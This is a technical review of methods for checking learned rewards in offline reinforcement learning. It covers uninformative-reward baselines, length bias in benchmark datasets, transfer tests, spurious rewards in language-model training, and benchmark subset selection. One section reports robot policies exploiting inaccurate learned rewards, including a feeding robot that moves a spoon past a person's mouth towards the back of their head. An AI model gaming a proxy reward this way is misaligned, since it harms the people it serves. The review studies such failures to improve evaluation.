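With the reversed reward, the ordinary algorithm favours falling, while the pessimistic one favours staying up. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a "survival instinct". Behavioural cloning lacks it because it copies actions one at a time without accounting for where they lead. In a small grid world with a key to reach and lava to avoid, a pessimistic algorithm solved the task with each of the three wrong rewards, while behavioural cloning failed.

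Staying within the data helps an agent only if the behaviour that keeps it there is also good. This can happen when a dataset has a length bias, meaning that its longer episodes have higher true returns. Li and colleagues plotted return against episode length for each D4RL dataset. In hopper-medium, return was almost proportional to length, because a Hopper that stays up longer collects more health bonus and travels further. Most of the other Hopper and Walker2d datasets also had a strong length bias. HalfCheetah datasets cannot have one, since every episode lasts 1,000 steps.

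The table shows ATAC's mean scores over ten seeds, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. "Medium-replay" datasets combine data from many policies, and "medium-expert" datasets combine data from a mediocre policy and an expert.

| Dataset | Behavioural cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
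| hopper-medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| walker2d-medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On hopper-medium, training on any of the three wrong rewards worked better than behavioural cloning or training on the true reward. The resulting policies stayed up for almost the full 1,000 steps, compared with 457 for the average episode in the data. On halfcheetah-medium, policies trained on the wrong rewards did little more than reproduce the data, as one would expect without a length bias.

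Training on mixed datasets requires the true reward because the data contain several ways to survive, some much better than others. The clearest example is PSPI on hopper-medium-replay. Its policy stayed up for all 1,000 steps with either reward, but it scored 101.4 with the true reward and 32.4 with the zero reward, which is about what a Hopper gets for standing still. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, both the expert and the mediocre policy survive every episode, and ATAC lost about half its score without the true reward.

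Expert datasets are an exception because they need no length bias. Almost the only way to stay within an expert's data is to act like the expert, so every reward worked on halfcheetah-expert.

### Two complications in the experiment

Li and colleagues chose the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward. They tested up to four settings and kept the one with the highest true score, so the policies trained on a zero reward had some indirect help from the true reward. This is acceptable for a benchmark check, since the purpose is to find out how well an uninformative reward could do if a researcher tuned it as carefully as a new method. Someone without access to the true reward could not choose the setting this way.

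Tuning may also explain a disagreement between the two papers. With the zero reward on halfcheetah-medium-replay, Li and colleagues' tuned version of CQL lost about 29% of its true-reward score. Shin and colleagues used the settings suggested by CQL's developers, and their version lost 79.6% even with the better of their two constant rewards.

For the wrong-reward runs only, Li and colleagues edited the Hopper and Walker2d data to remove the step on which the robot falls. If they had left it in, the agent could have stayed within the data by falling. The wrong-reward and true-reward runs in the table therefore differ in their data as well as their rewards.

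To separate the two effects, they also trained on the true reward with those steps removed. ATAC and PSPI mostly scored about the same as before, but CQL's score on walker2d-medium dropped from 81.4 to 2.1. CQL had scored 2.0 with the zero reward, so that failure comes from the missing steps and isn't evidence of how the reward affects it. The missing steps also explain part of ATAC's oddest result. On hopper-random, ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward and 30.5 with the reversed one, but removing the steps with falls while keeping the true reward raised its score to 18.8.

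### When a wrong reward is enough

Li and colleagues prove that an algorithm trained on a wrong reward can still learn a good policy if three conditions and some technical assumptions hold. The data must include everything the best policy would do, and the algorithm must be pessimistic enough. The data must also have a "positive bias", meaning that any policy that stays within the data and does well on the wrong reward also does nearly as well as possible on the true one. The learned policy is then close to the best possible and rarely leaves the data. The remaining gap shrinks as the dataset grows and the algorithm becomes more pessimistic.

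The theorem depends mostly on the condition on bias, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. It is useful mainly because Li and colleagues also show that recognisable kinds of data meet this condition, including data from an optimal policy and data in which longer episodes are closer to optimal. The theorem does not account for how hard it may be to find a policy that survives. A dataset from a randomly acting Hopper probably fails the first condition.

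They estimate the bias of a dataset as

bias = J* / max(J* − J_worst, 0),

where J* is the best achievable return and J_worst is the lowest true return among the policies trained on the zero, random and reversed rewards. If J* is 100, ATAC's worst score of 91.5 on hopper-medium gives a bias of 100 / 8.5, or about 12. Its worst score of 41.0 on halfcheetah-medium-expert gives 1.7. The estimate is infinite for hopper-expert, where even the worst policy scored above 100.

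Like the degradation percentage, this estimate depends on the algorithm. IQL's worst score on hopper-expert was 48.5, which gives a bias of only 1.9. The bias is high only if all three wrong rewards work, whereas degradation is low if even one uninformative reward works. Degradation is the better check on a reward learning result, because one uninformative reward that does as well as the new method is enough to undermine the claim. A reversed reward is also informative, since it penalizes exactly what the true reward favors.

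### A flaw in the benchmark or a strength of the method

These results can cast doubt on the benchmark even as a test of ordinary offline reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues warn that biased data can give some algorithms a hidden advantage, because a high score may come from survival rather than an ability to maximise return. They recommend training every algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one. A ranking of offline algorithms on such datasets may partly reflect how pessimistic they are.

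Li and colleagues also present the effect as a strength. Rewards are hard to write, so an algorithm that works with a poor one could be valuable where good data are available. To test this, they removed every unsafe step from 16 datasets of simulated navigation tasks and ran ATAC on the rest, with the true reward but no safety rule. It stayed within the cost limit on 9 of the 16 tasks. The best specialised safety algorithm for each task, which was given the full dataset and the limit, did so on 7. ATAC failed badly on all four "circle" tasks. These results come from only three seeds.

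Both readings are right, but they support different claims. The bias in hopper-medium helps an engineer who wants a Hopper that stays up, but it prevents a researcher from using the dataset to test whether a method learned the goal. The bias can also hurt the engineer, because it pulls the learned policy towards any unwanted behaviour in the data. For example, Li and colleagues warn that relabelling data with a different reward may not correct social biases in them.

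The bias can come from how researchers record the data. For 15 robot manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, Li and colleagues ended each episode at success and marked it as finished, while failed attempts ran to a 500-step limit. When trained on these data, ATAC inserted a peg in 82% of trials with the true reward and 92% with the reversed one. Every episode in the original Meta-World lasts 500 steps, and Li and colleagues say its data would generally not have this bias.

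Researchers can also design tasks that need a reward. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random 200-step episodes of a cart with a pole attached, and used the same data to teach three goals from preferences, which were to balance the pole, spin it clockwise and spin it anticlockwise. The balancing policy balanced the pole for 111 steps per episode, compared with 23 in the data. The clockwise policy spun it the right way for 128 steps and the anticlockwise policy for 190, compared with 71 and 72 in the data. No single uninformative reward could have produced both directions of spin from the same dataset, so the difference must have come from the preferences.

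### The check in recent preference learning

At least one recent paper includes a zero-reward baseline. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) developed a way to choose informative comparisons, so that a reward can be learned from as few as 60 of them. They followed Shin and colleagues in training one policy on the true reward and another on a zero reward for each of 12 D4RL datasets. On most of the datasets, policies trained on the learned rewards scored no higher than the true-reward policy and no lower than the zero-reward policy.

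The learned rewards differed markedly in how well they predicted the judge's choices, but they led to policies of similar quality, so Zhou and Biyik claim better reward learning but not better policies. When the two reference scores are close together on a dataset, the policies should be similar however good the learned rewards are. Similar policies despite a large gap between the scores suggest that the differences between the learned rewards did not matter for that task.

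The check would also be useful for methods that learn from the data before they see any preferences. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) first train on a dataset without rewards, then use preferences to find and refine a policy. They report that their method makes better use of preferences than earlier offline methods. A score obtained without any preferences would show how much of the final performance came from the first stage.

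Like the constant-reward test for online training, this check replaces the learned reward, here with zero, the dataset's average reward or random numbers. Training with each replacement is tuned as carefully as training with the learned reward. A policy trained on the true reward should clearly beat both a random policy and behavioural cloning. If it doesn't, either the algorithm has failed or a reward can add little on that dataset, and in both cases the comparison is a poor test of reward learning. Averaging results across datasets before comparing the rewards can hide the few datasets where the reward matters.

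### Random rewards in language models

A similar problem has appeared in language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers questions and a program rewards the correct answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, assigned the rewards at random. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to help models in the Llama3 and OLMo2 families. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to a step in the training algorithm that limits the size of updates, which can strengthen habits a model already has. One of Qwen's habits was to reason by writing code without running it, and the share of answers that did so rose from 65% to over 90%.

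Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gain but points to test problems in Qwen's original training data. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Qwen could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given 60% of each one, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers, including that of Shao and colleagues, understated how well the models did before training, which would exaggerate the gains. But the effect is not limited to Qwen. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards raised the accuracy of an early version of OLMo-2 from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, even though the training questions were meaningless strings under an instruction to solve a maths problem. *Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as unresolved, but concludes that a benchmark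 older than the model can make any reward look useful. Shao and colleagues recommend testing new training methods on several families of models, since a result from Qwen alone may reflect the model more than the reward.

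## Testing a learned reward after the task changes

A learned reward can easily beat a constant or zero reward and still be wrong, because many different rewards lead to the same policy on the training task. This hardly matters if the only goal is to make Walker2d walk. But a common reason for learning a reward instead of copying the expert is that the reward should remain useful when the robot or its surroundings change, and a good policy on the original task is weak evidence that it will.

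### Why behaviour does not determine the reward

The undetermined constant is only one source of ambiguity. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Demonstrations also contain no information about states that nobody can reach.

Potential-based shaping is a less obvious case. Take any function Φ(s) that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and define a new reward

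r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode, the potentials cancel. The first two steps add

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀),

and each later step cancels the leftover term in the same way. If the potential is zero once the episode is over, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent has no influence over where it starts, so the change adds the same amount to every policy's return and the ranking of policies stays the same. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published this result in 1999. For reward learning, it means that no number of demonstrations on one task can distinguish r from r′. Comparisons between short stretches of behaviour can reveal more, because stretches that end in different states receive different additions.

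When the dynamics change, the true and learned rewards can stop favoring the same behavior. Many methods learn a reward that depends only on the state and action, which fixes the term γΦ(s′) at its value under the old dynamics. Suppose a robot at a junction can turn left into a room with a charger or right into an empty room, and the episode ends one step later. The true reward is 1 for the step in the charger room and zero otherwise. The learned reward adds a potential of 5 in the charger room, with a discount factor of 1. It therefore gives 5 for turning left and 1 − 5 = −4 for the step in the charger room.

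| Maze | Action | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Left, to the charger | 1 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Training | Right, to the empty room | 0 | 0 |
| Rooms swapped | Left, to the empty room | 0 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| Rooms swapped | Right, to the charger | 1 | 0 − 4 = −4 |

The two rewards give identical returns in the training maze, but after the swap, an agent trained on the learned reward turns away from the charger.

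One remedy is to let the learned reward depend only on the state, so that it cannot reward an action, such as turning left, for its own sake. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) tried this on a 7 × 7 grid where the true reward was minus the distance to a target, and recovered a reward that closely matched it. A state-only reward cannot exactly match the true rewards of the benchmark robots, because those include a penalty for effort, which depends on the action.

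Another remedy is to watch the expert under several sets of dynamics. After the swap in the example, seeing the expert turn right would rule out the learned reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) cites earlier theory showing that two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough to resolve the ambiguity. That theory assumes the expert acts with a certain amount of randomness, so that the frequency of each action indicates how much worse the alternatives are.

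### Three tests, from weakest to strongest

The test that takes the least work uses held-out data. The researcher sets aside some comparisons or demonstrations and checks how well the learned reward predicts them. The reward fails if it predicts comparisons little better than chance, or predicts the held-out data much worse than the training data. If it passes, it is accurate on behaviour that resembles the data, but a policy trained on that reward may behave differently.

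A retraining test addresses that gap. The researcher freezes the reward, discards any policy trained alongside it, and trains a new policy from scratch on the same task. This is a demanding test for adversarial methods, because their classifier only had to correct the mistakes of the policy it was training with. The reward fails the test if the new policy gets a high learned return but a low true return. If both returns are low, the training algorithm may be at fault. To check whether the problem is the reward or the algorithm, the researcher can also train a policy on the true reward and score it with the learned reward. If the learned reward ranks this better policy below the retrained one, more training won't help.

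Park (2025) used this procedure to test *BiCQL-ML*, a method that learns a reward offline without training a policy. Park froze the learned reward, trained SAC on it in the simulator, and compared the result with behavioural cloning, DAC and ValueDICE, another imitation method. With one demonstration, BiCQL-ML led on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, but ValueDICE was slightly ahead on HalfCheetah, although Park writes in the abstract that BiCQL-ML "consistently outperforms" the other methods. The three tasks on which it led all end early when the robot becomes unhealthy, and Park did not test a constant reward as a baseline. The comparison also favours BiCQL-ML over behavioural cloning, which does not train in the simulator.

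In a transfer test, the researcher freezes the learned reward, changes the task's dynamics, and trains a new policy in the changed task. The learned reward fails if this policy earns much less true return than one trained there on the true reward. Running the original policy in the changed task is also useful, because if that policy still does well, the change was too small to show any benefit from having a learned reward.

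Changing the goal is more complicated because it changes the true reward. The method needs some information about the new goal, and the test then measures how well the method combines that information with what it learned before.

### Accurate rewards that led to bad policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) gave the best-known demonstration that a held-out test is not enough, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used three simulated robot-arm tasks: moving the arm's tip to a target (Reacher), bringing a spoon of food to a person's mouth (Feeding), and scratching a spot on a person's arm (Itch Scratching). They added random actions to an expert policy to produce behaviour of varying quality, and learned each reward from 52,326 error-free comparisons. Then they trained new policies on the frozen rewards, with three seeds each.

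| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward | Learned return of the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 | 16.6 and 10.3 |

In the last column, the first value is for the policy trained on the learned reward. On all three tasks, this policy earned a higher learned return than the policy trained on the true reward, so the training algorithm worked and the learned reward was wrong.

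In nearly all of the Feeding robot's data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward rose as the signed distance between spoon and mouth fell, when it should have depended on the absolute distance. The two distances are equivalent in front of the face, but the signed distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In Reacher, high speed happened to go with high reward slightly more often than not, and the arm learned to fold up and spin.

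The dynamics and the goal stayed the same in these experiments, but training a policy was enough to take the robot outside the data. Tien and colleagues confirmed this with EPIC, which measures the distance between two rewards while ignoring differences due to shaping. On the training data, rewards learned from noisy comparisons were closer to the true reward than those learned from noise-free comparisons, but they were further from it on the states that the new policies visited. Even a direct comparison with the true reward therefore depends on which states the researcher uses.

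Performance also depends on what the reward model can observe. In another Feeding experiment, hiding information about the food cut the success rate from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. A policy with the same limited observations succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward. On Itch Scratching, neither more data nor a larger model fixed the problem, but giving the model a feature that recorded a successful scratch raised performance sharply.

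Tien and colleagues chose these tasks because the problem occurs in them, so the results establish that a learned reward can be highly accurate and still useless, but not how often this happens. They also learned each reward once, from a fixed dataset. Asking for new comparisons as the policy improved might have exposed the spinning arm early, and they recommend more work on this approach.

### Gains on the robots, task by task

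In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) changed both the dynamics and the goal. They disabled some of the robot's joints or legs and varied its direction of movement and, on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, its speed. This gave 12 combinations for HalfCheetah. Nine had full demonstrations, and the other three were targets. In one target, the robot had to walk forward with only its front leg working. The demonstrations included robots with only the front leg working that had other goals, and other robots walking forward, but not this combination.

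ConTraIRL trains one network to recognise the dynamics regardless of the goal, and another to recognise the goal regardless of the dynamics. The reward for a state is its similarity to experts with the same dynamics plus its similarity to experts with the same goal, at the same stage of the movement. The simulator supplies the stage as one of 20 labels.

Chen and colleagues aimed instead to make training more stable. Their method, Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO), limits how much the reward can change in each update. They compared it with 12 other methods on unchanged tasks, using one demonstration for each of the five MuJoCo robots. The table gives each method's lead over its best competitor as a fraction of the expert's return. The middle column compares ConTraIRL only with TraIRL, an earlier method that does not separate dynamics from goals.

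| Task | ConTraIRL: new pairs of dynamics and goal | ConTraIRL over TraIRL: new dynamics, same goal | PIRO: unchanged task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | +0.04 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| HalfCheetah | +0.03 | 0.00 | +0.06 |
| Walker2d | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| Swimmer | +0.07 | −0.01 | Not tested |
| Humanoid | Not tested | Not tested | +0.07 |
| Hopper | Not tested | Not tested | −0.05 |

Gui and colleagues claim that ConTraIRL "consistently improves performance" on new pairs, and it did have the highest mean on all four robots. But its lead on Swimmer was more than twice its lead on HalfCheetah, and it disappeared when only the dynamics changed. The HalfCheetah lead is also uncertain, because PCIL, the strongest competitor there, scores 0.92 in the main results and 0.89 in a second table for what appears to be the same setting, a difference as large as the lead.

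The large relative gain on Swimmer is small in absolute terms. The expert earned only about 56 points, so the gain of 0.07 is about 4 points, compared with 170 points for the gain of 0.03 on HalfCheetah. Good policies on the standard Swimmer earn over 300. Some of the targets have a disabled joint, which must lower the highest possible score, but the listed SAC settings also include the discount factor of 0.99 that Franceschetti and colleagues found to cause poor swimming. A score of 0.97 may therefore mean that ConTraIRL matched a weak expert.

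The result also depends heavily on expert data from the target task. By default, every method was given 20% of the states from one expert run on that task. The table shows the results on HalfCheetah with fewer states.

| Share of target states shown | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConTraIRL | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| PCIL | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

At 10% the lead over PCIL grows to 0.16, which is better evidence for the method than the main result. Every method failed with no target states, and Gui and colleagues say that transfer without such help is outside the scope of their work. They also trained the reward and the target policy together, so the experiment did not test a frozen reward.

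ConTraIRL's developers attribute the gains to separating dynamics from goals. A version with a single network scored only 0.27 on Ant, which shows that ConTraIRL needs the separation. But PCIL scored 0.89 on Ant without separating them, so other methods can do well without it. The evidence for ConTraIRL is stronger on simulated care tasks, such as feeding a person with an obstacle in the way. It succeeded in 62% of trials on these tasks, compared with 31% for the next best method.

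Chen and colleagues say that PIRO "matches or surpasses" the best existing methods, which is fair for eight of their nine tasks, but GAIL did better on Hopper. On the four maze and robot-hand tasks, PIRO led by between 20% and 47% of the expert's return, much more than on any of the MuJoCo robots.

Chen and colleagues tested transfer only by adding wind to LunarLander, a task in which a spacecraft has to land, after the reward had been learned. They show pictures of the landings, some of which failed, and conclude that the reward is robust. They give no scores and no comparison with a policy trained on the true reward in the same wind, so readers cannot tell how well the learned reward transferred.

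Both papers test on Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and in both the lead is largest on Walker2d and smallest on HalfCheetah. With a single demonstration, Park's method fell behind only on HalfCheetah. Three papers with different competitors are too few to establish a pattern, but testing only on Walker2d would have shown a gain about twice as large as testing only on HalfCheetah.

### Transfer in small, controlled tasks

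Villin and colleagues asked under which dynamics an expert should demonstrate a task when demonstrations are hard to collect. Their method first cycles through the available dynamics, then repeatedly picks those expected to reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They tested it on random tasks with 20 states and five actions, in sets of ten that shared a reward but differed in dynamics. After 100 demonstrations, they used each learned reward to train policies under 1,000 new sets of dynamics. The table shows the largest shortfall in return, averaged over 20 runs and multiplied by 100.

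| Demonstrations from | Dynamics all about equally different | Some similar, some very different |
|---|---|---|
| One set of dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Each in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Active choice after cycling | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |

When the dynamics all differed from one another by about the same amount, nearly all of the benefit came from using several of them, and it hardly mattered which. Active choice helped much more in sets where the differences were uneven, cutting the worst shortfall by about a third compared with taking each in turn. In sets where all the dynamics revealed the same information, active choice had no advantage, and methods that imitate the expert were competitive.

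The abstract claims only that the method "significantly reduces" the demonstrations needed, while the introduction puts the saving at up to five times. That figure comes from a set of 100 mazes, where choosing mazes actively from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking them in turn achieved with 100. The version with a cycling phase, the one covered by the paper's guarantees, needed about 60 to catch up. The method often picked mazes with unreachable goals, where an expert's random wandering reveals that all the reachable squares are worth the same. All of these tasks are small enough to solve exactly, so the results do not show whether active choice would help on a MuJoCo robot.

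Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how errors in a learned reward carry over into a new task. The usual approach learns the reward in the old task, freezes it, and then solves the new task, so any error in the reward affects the new solution directly. Their coupled approach solves the equations for both tasks together, which removes the main effect of that error. Because many rewards can explain the expert's behavior equally well, they choose one by assuming a fixed reward for one reference action in every state, and the transferred reward is the true one only if that assumption is correct.

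Both approaches were tested on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight possible treatments, using "no treatment" as the reference action. With 2,500 episodes of expert data, the coupled approach reduced the squared error in the estimated value of each state from 83.38 to 6.74. The policy's regret, which is how far its return falls short of the best possible, fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. At two other levels of randomness in the target policy, regret fell by 4% and 1%. These results strongly support the claim that coupling improves value estimates on this simulator, but the resulting policy was only slightly better.

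A variant of the coupled approach had the same regret as the main version, 0.168, but its reward error was 18.62, compared with 4.76 for the main version. So a fairly inaccurate reward can produce a good policy even after the dynamics have changed.

### Who supplies the comparisons and demonstrations

Most of these experiments used ideal teachers, such as a judge who never makes a mistake. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with less reliable judges. They start from the Bradley–Terry formula, put in the true return of each stretch, and multiply it by a number β that sets how consistent the judge is. The benchmark has six judges:

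- Oracle always picks the better stretch.
- Stoc follows the formula with β = 1.
- Mistake gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- Skip declines to answer when both stretches are poor.
- Equal calls a tie when the returns are close.
- Myopic gives more weight to the end of a stretch. Each step back in time counts for 10% less, so a reward 20 steps before the end has 12% of its full weight.

PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO in most cases on two walking tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and two robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, with ten runs each. Its advantage was especially clear on the arm tasks. Both methods often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, the judges that can give wrong answers. On the four-legged Quadruped, the Equal and Skip judges led to better policies than Oracle, the perfect judge.

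Stoc's reliability as a judge depends on the scale of the task's rewards. With β = 1, it picks the better of two stretches 99% of the time if their returns differ by 5, but only 52% of the time if they differ by 0.1. A method that performs well with Stoc on one task may therefore do so only because Stoc's answers are more accurate there.

Tien and colleagues used similar judges and found that Skip led to much worse policies than a perfect judge, the opposite of the Quadruped result. The difference in tasks could explain the disagreement, as could the difference in how comparisons were collected. PEBBLE collects comparisons of new behaviour throughout training, while Tien and colleagues used a fixed dataset, in which skipped comparisons are never replaced. Lee and colleagues did not explore in depth whether rewards learned from imperfect judges still work under new dynamics.

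Results can also depend on where the demonstrations come from. Orsini and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, varied more than 50 design choices in adversarial imitation and trained over 500,000 agents, using demonstrations from both trained policies and people. The ranking of the choices differed between the two sources. They concluded that demonstrations from trained policies are a poor substitute for human ones, and that testing only on the former can favour algorithms that do badly when learning from human demonstrations.

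The demonstrations for ConTraIRL and for active choice came from artificial experts, which limits what those results show. One of PIRO's tasks, in which a robot hand turns a pen, uses human demonstrations. PIRO reached 24% of the expert's return on that task with ten demonstrations, compared with 93% or more on the MuJoCo robots with one. The hand is also much harder to control than a Hopper, so the low score may have little to do with the human data. Repeating the task with demonstrations from a trained policy would show how much the human data matters.

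## Choosing the set of tasks and its size

The checks so far apply to one task at a time. A comparison between methods also depends on which tasks the experimenter includes, and the method that ranks first on a set of the usual size often does not rank first on a larger one.

In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in offline learning. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, 57 for continuous control and 57 for Atari games, though only five of the algorithms ran on Atari. For most pairs of algorithm and dataset, they tried about 200 combinations of settings and averaged the scores of the best quarter. A score of 0 matches a random policy and a score of 1 matches the average episode in the dataset, so a policy that improves on its data scores above 1.

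### Comparing two rankings

Kendall's tau takes each pair of methods in turn and checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

As a small example, the table compares four of the ten algorithms on two families of tasks. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot walks through a maze, and in Adroit, a robot hand handles objects. Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT) imitates the data and predicts several actions at a time. Decision Transformer (DT) predicts the action that would lead to a requested return. Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) looks for valuable actions only among those similar to the data. BCP is behavioural cloning on the episodes with the highest returns. Each entry in the table is an algorithm's interquartile mean (IQM), the mean of the middle half of its scores, on one family.

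| Method | AntMaze | Adroit |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 0.88 (1st) | 0.61 (3rd) |
| DT | 0.56 (2nd) | 0.75 (1st) |
| BCQ | 0.50 (3rd) | 0.57 (4th) |
| BCP | 0.25 (4th) | 0.69 (2nd) |

Four methods form six pairs. ACT beats BCQ in both families, and so does DT, which also beats BCP in both. The other three pairs (ACT and DT, ACT and BCP, BCQ and BCP) change order. Tau is therefore (3 − 3) / 6 = 0, and the AntMaze ranking predicts the order of a random pair on Adroit no better than a coin toss. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (τ + 1) / 2. Some papers, including *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), instead use the Kendall-tau distance, which is the number of pairs that change order, here 3.

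Tau gives a reversal between two nearly equal methods the same weight as one between the best and the worst. This is a problem on the MuJoCo robots, where the order among seven of the ten algorithms is mostly noise. Their IQMs all fall between 1.017 and 1.035, and each of their 95% intervals is wider than that range.

### How often a subset picks another winner

ACT ranks first on the full set of 57 continuous-control datasets. To find out how often a smaller benchmark would have led to a different conclusion, Omi and colleagues drew 2,000 random subsets at each of four sizes. They ranked the algorithms on every subset by the IQM and by the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall below a score of 1, with scores above 1 counted as no shortfall. They counted a subset as conflicting with the full set only when a single algorithm other than ACT came first on both measures.

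| Datasets in the subset | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsets with a different winner | 24.7% | 23.8% | 20.8% | 15.45% | about 10% |

Reporting only one of the two measures carries at least this risk, because a subset can mislead on a single measure too.

They then searched the subsets for ones that favoured particular algorithms. Three of the subsets they found each put a different algorithm first by a margin on both measures: ACT with 12 datasets, DT with 10, and BCQ with 12. The original evaluation of DT on continuous control used 12 datasets, so a reader would not find a benchmark of this size suspicious.

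Rankings on language benchmarks also depend on which tasks are included. Dehghani and colleagues ranked more than 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. Across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks, six different models ranked first.

Winners change between subsets because different algorithms lead in different families of tasks.

| Family | Datasets | Who or what produced the data | Leader |
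|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo robots | 28 | Trained policies | IQL by IQM, ACT by optimality gap |
| Adroit hand | 12 | People, trained policies, and clones of both | DT |
| PointMaze | 8 | A scripted controller | BCQ |
| AntMaze | 6 | A planner with a trained policy | ACT |
| Kitchen | 3 | People | ACT |
| Atari | 52 after filtering | Trained policies | BCP |

CQL came last on continuous control but third of five on Atari. Of the two overall winners, ACT ignores the rewards and BCP uses them only to decide which episodes to copy. As with the zero-reward policies on D4RL, a high score on such a suite may be weak evidence that an algorithm can learn from a reward.

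### What the subset experiment leaves open

Omi and colleagues drew each subset from the same 57 datasets they compared it with, so agreement would rise with subset size even if the scores were random. A subset of 20 already contains 35% of the full suite, and a subset of 57 would agree with it perfectly. If every score were an independent random number, a method's average over n datasets would still have a correlation of √(n/57) with its average over all 57, which is 0.42 for 10 datasets and 0.66 for 25. The 10% figure for 25 datasets therefore does not show how often a subset of that size would give the wrong winner for tasks outside the suite. A better test would be to split the 57 datasets into two groups with no overlap and compare the winners.

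The full suite also reflects choices about which tasks to include. Almost half of its continuous-control datasets come from the MuJoCo robots, and several are very similar, such as the three Hopper datasets that differ only in how long the policy that generated them had trained. Omi and colleagues also left out environments that every method solved easily. ACT's lead does not depend on the proportions, because it still comes first on both measures if each of the five continuous-control families gets equal weight, but another method could win on a suite with different families.

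### Rankings from different sources of data

Omi and colleagues also grouped the 57 datasets by source: people, cloned policies, trained policies, scripted controllers, or a planner with a trained policy. They ranked the algorithms within each group and compared the rankings. The mean tau between groups was 0.164 by optimality gap and 0.173 by IQM, compared with about 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes. They conclude that rankings transfer poorly between sources of expert data.

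The difference between a tau of 0.17 and one of 0.26 is only about two pairs of algorithms. Ten algorithms form 45 pairs, of which about 26 keep their order at a tau of 0.17 and about 28 at 0.26. Even the random groups agreed poorly, because most had only four to eight datasets.

The groups also differ in their tasks. All eight scripted datasets are PointMaze, and all six datasets from a planner with a trained policy are AntMaze. A low tau between the groups could come from the mazes and robots as easily as from the source of the data.

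Adroit allows a cleaner comparison, because each of its four tasks has data from people, from a trained policy and from a mixture that includes a clone. In one of them, the hand has to open a door:

| Data for the door task | ACT | DT |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Mixture with a cloned policy | 0.06 | 1.23 |
| Trained policy | 1.04 | 1.05 |

Every row uses the same task, yet either ACT or DT can win by a wide margin. The source of the data may not be the only cause, since the human dataset has just 25 demonstrations. But a researcher who tested only on data from the trained policy would have seen no difference between the two methods.

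### Settings against seeds

A comparison between badly tuned methods is unreliable even on a broad set of tasks. Omi and colleagues found that scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between random seeds for 92% of 731 pairs of algorithm and dataset, and for 83% after they removed outlying settings.

These percentages depend on the range of settings searched. Most learning rates, for example, ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01, which includes many poor values. Among the best quarter of settings, the choice of setting and the choice of seed mattered about equally. Extra seeds therefore do little until a method has been tuned properly, after which they become important.

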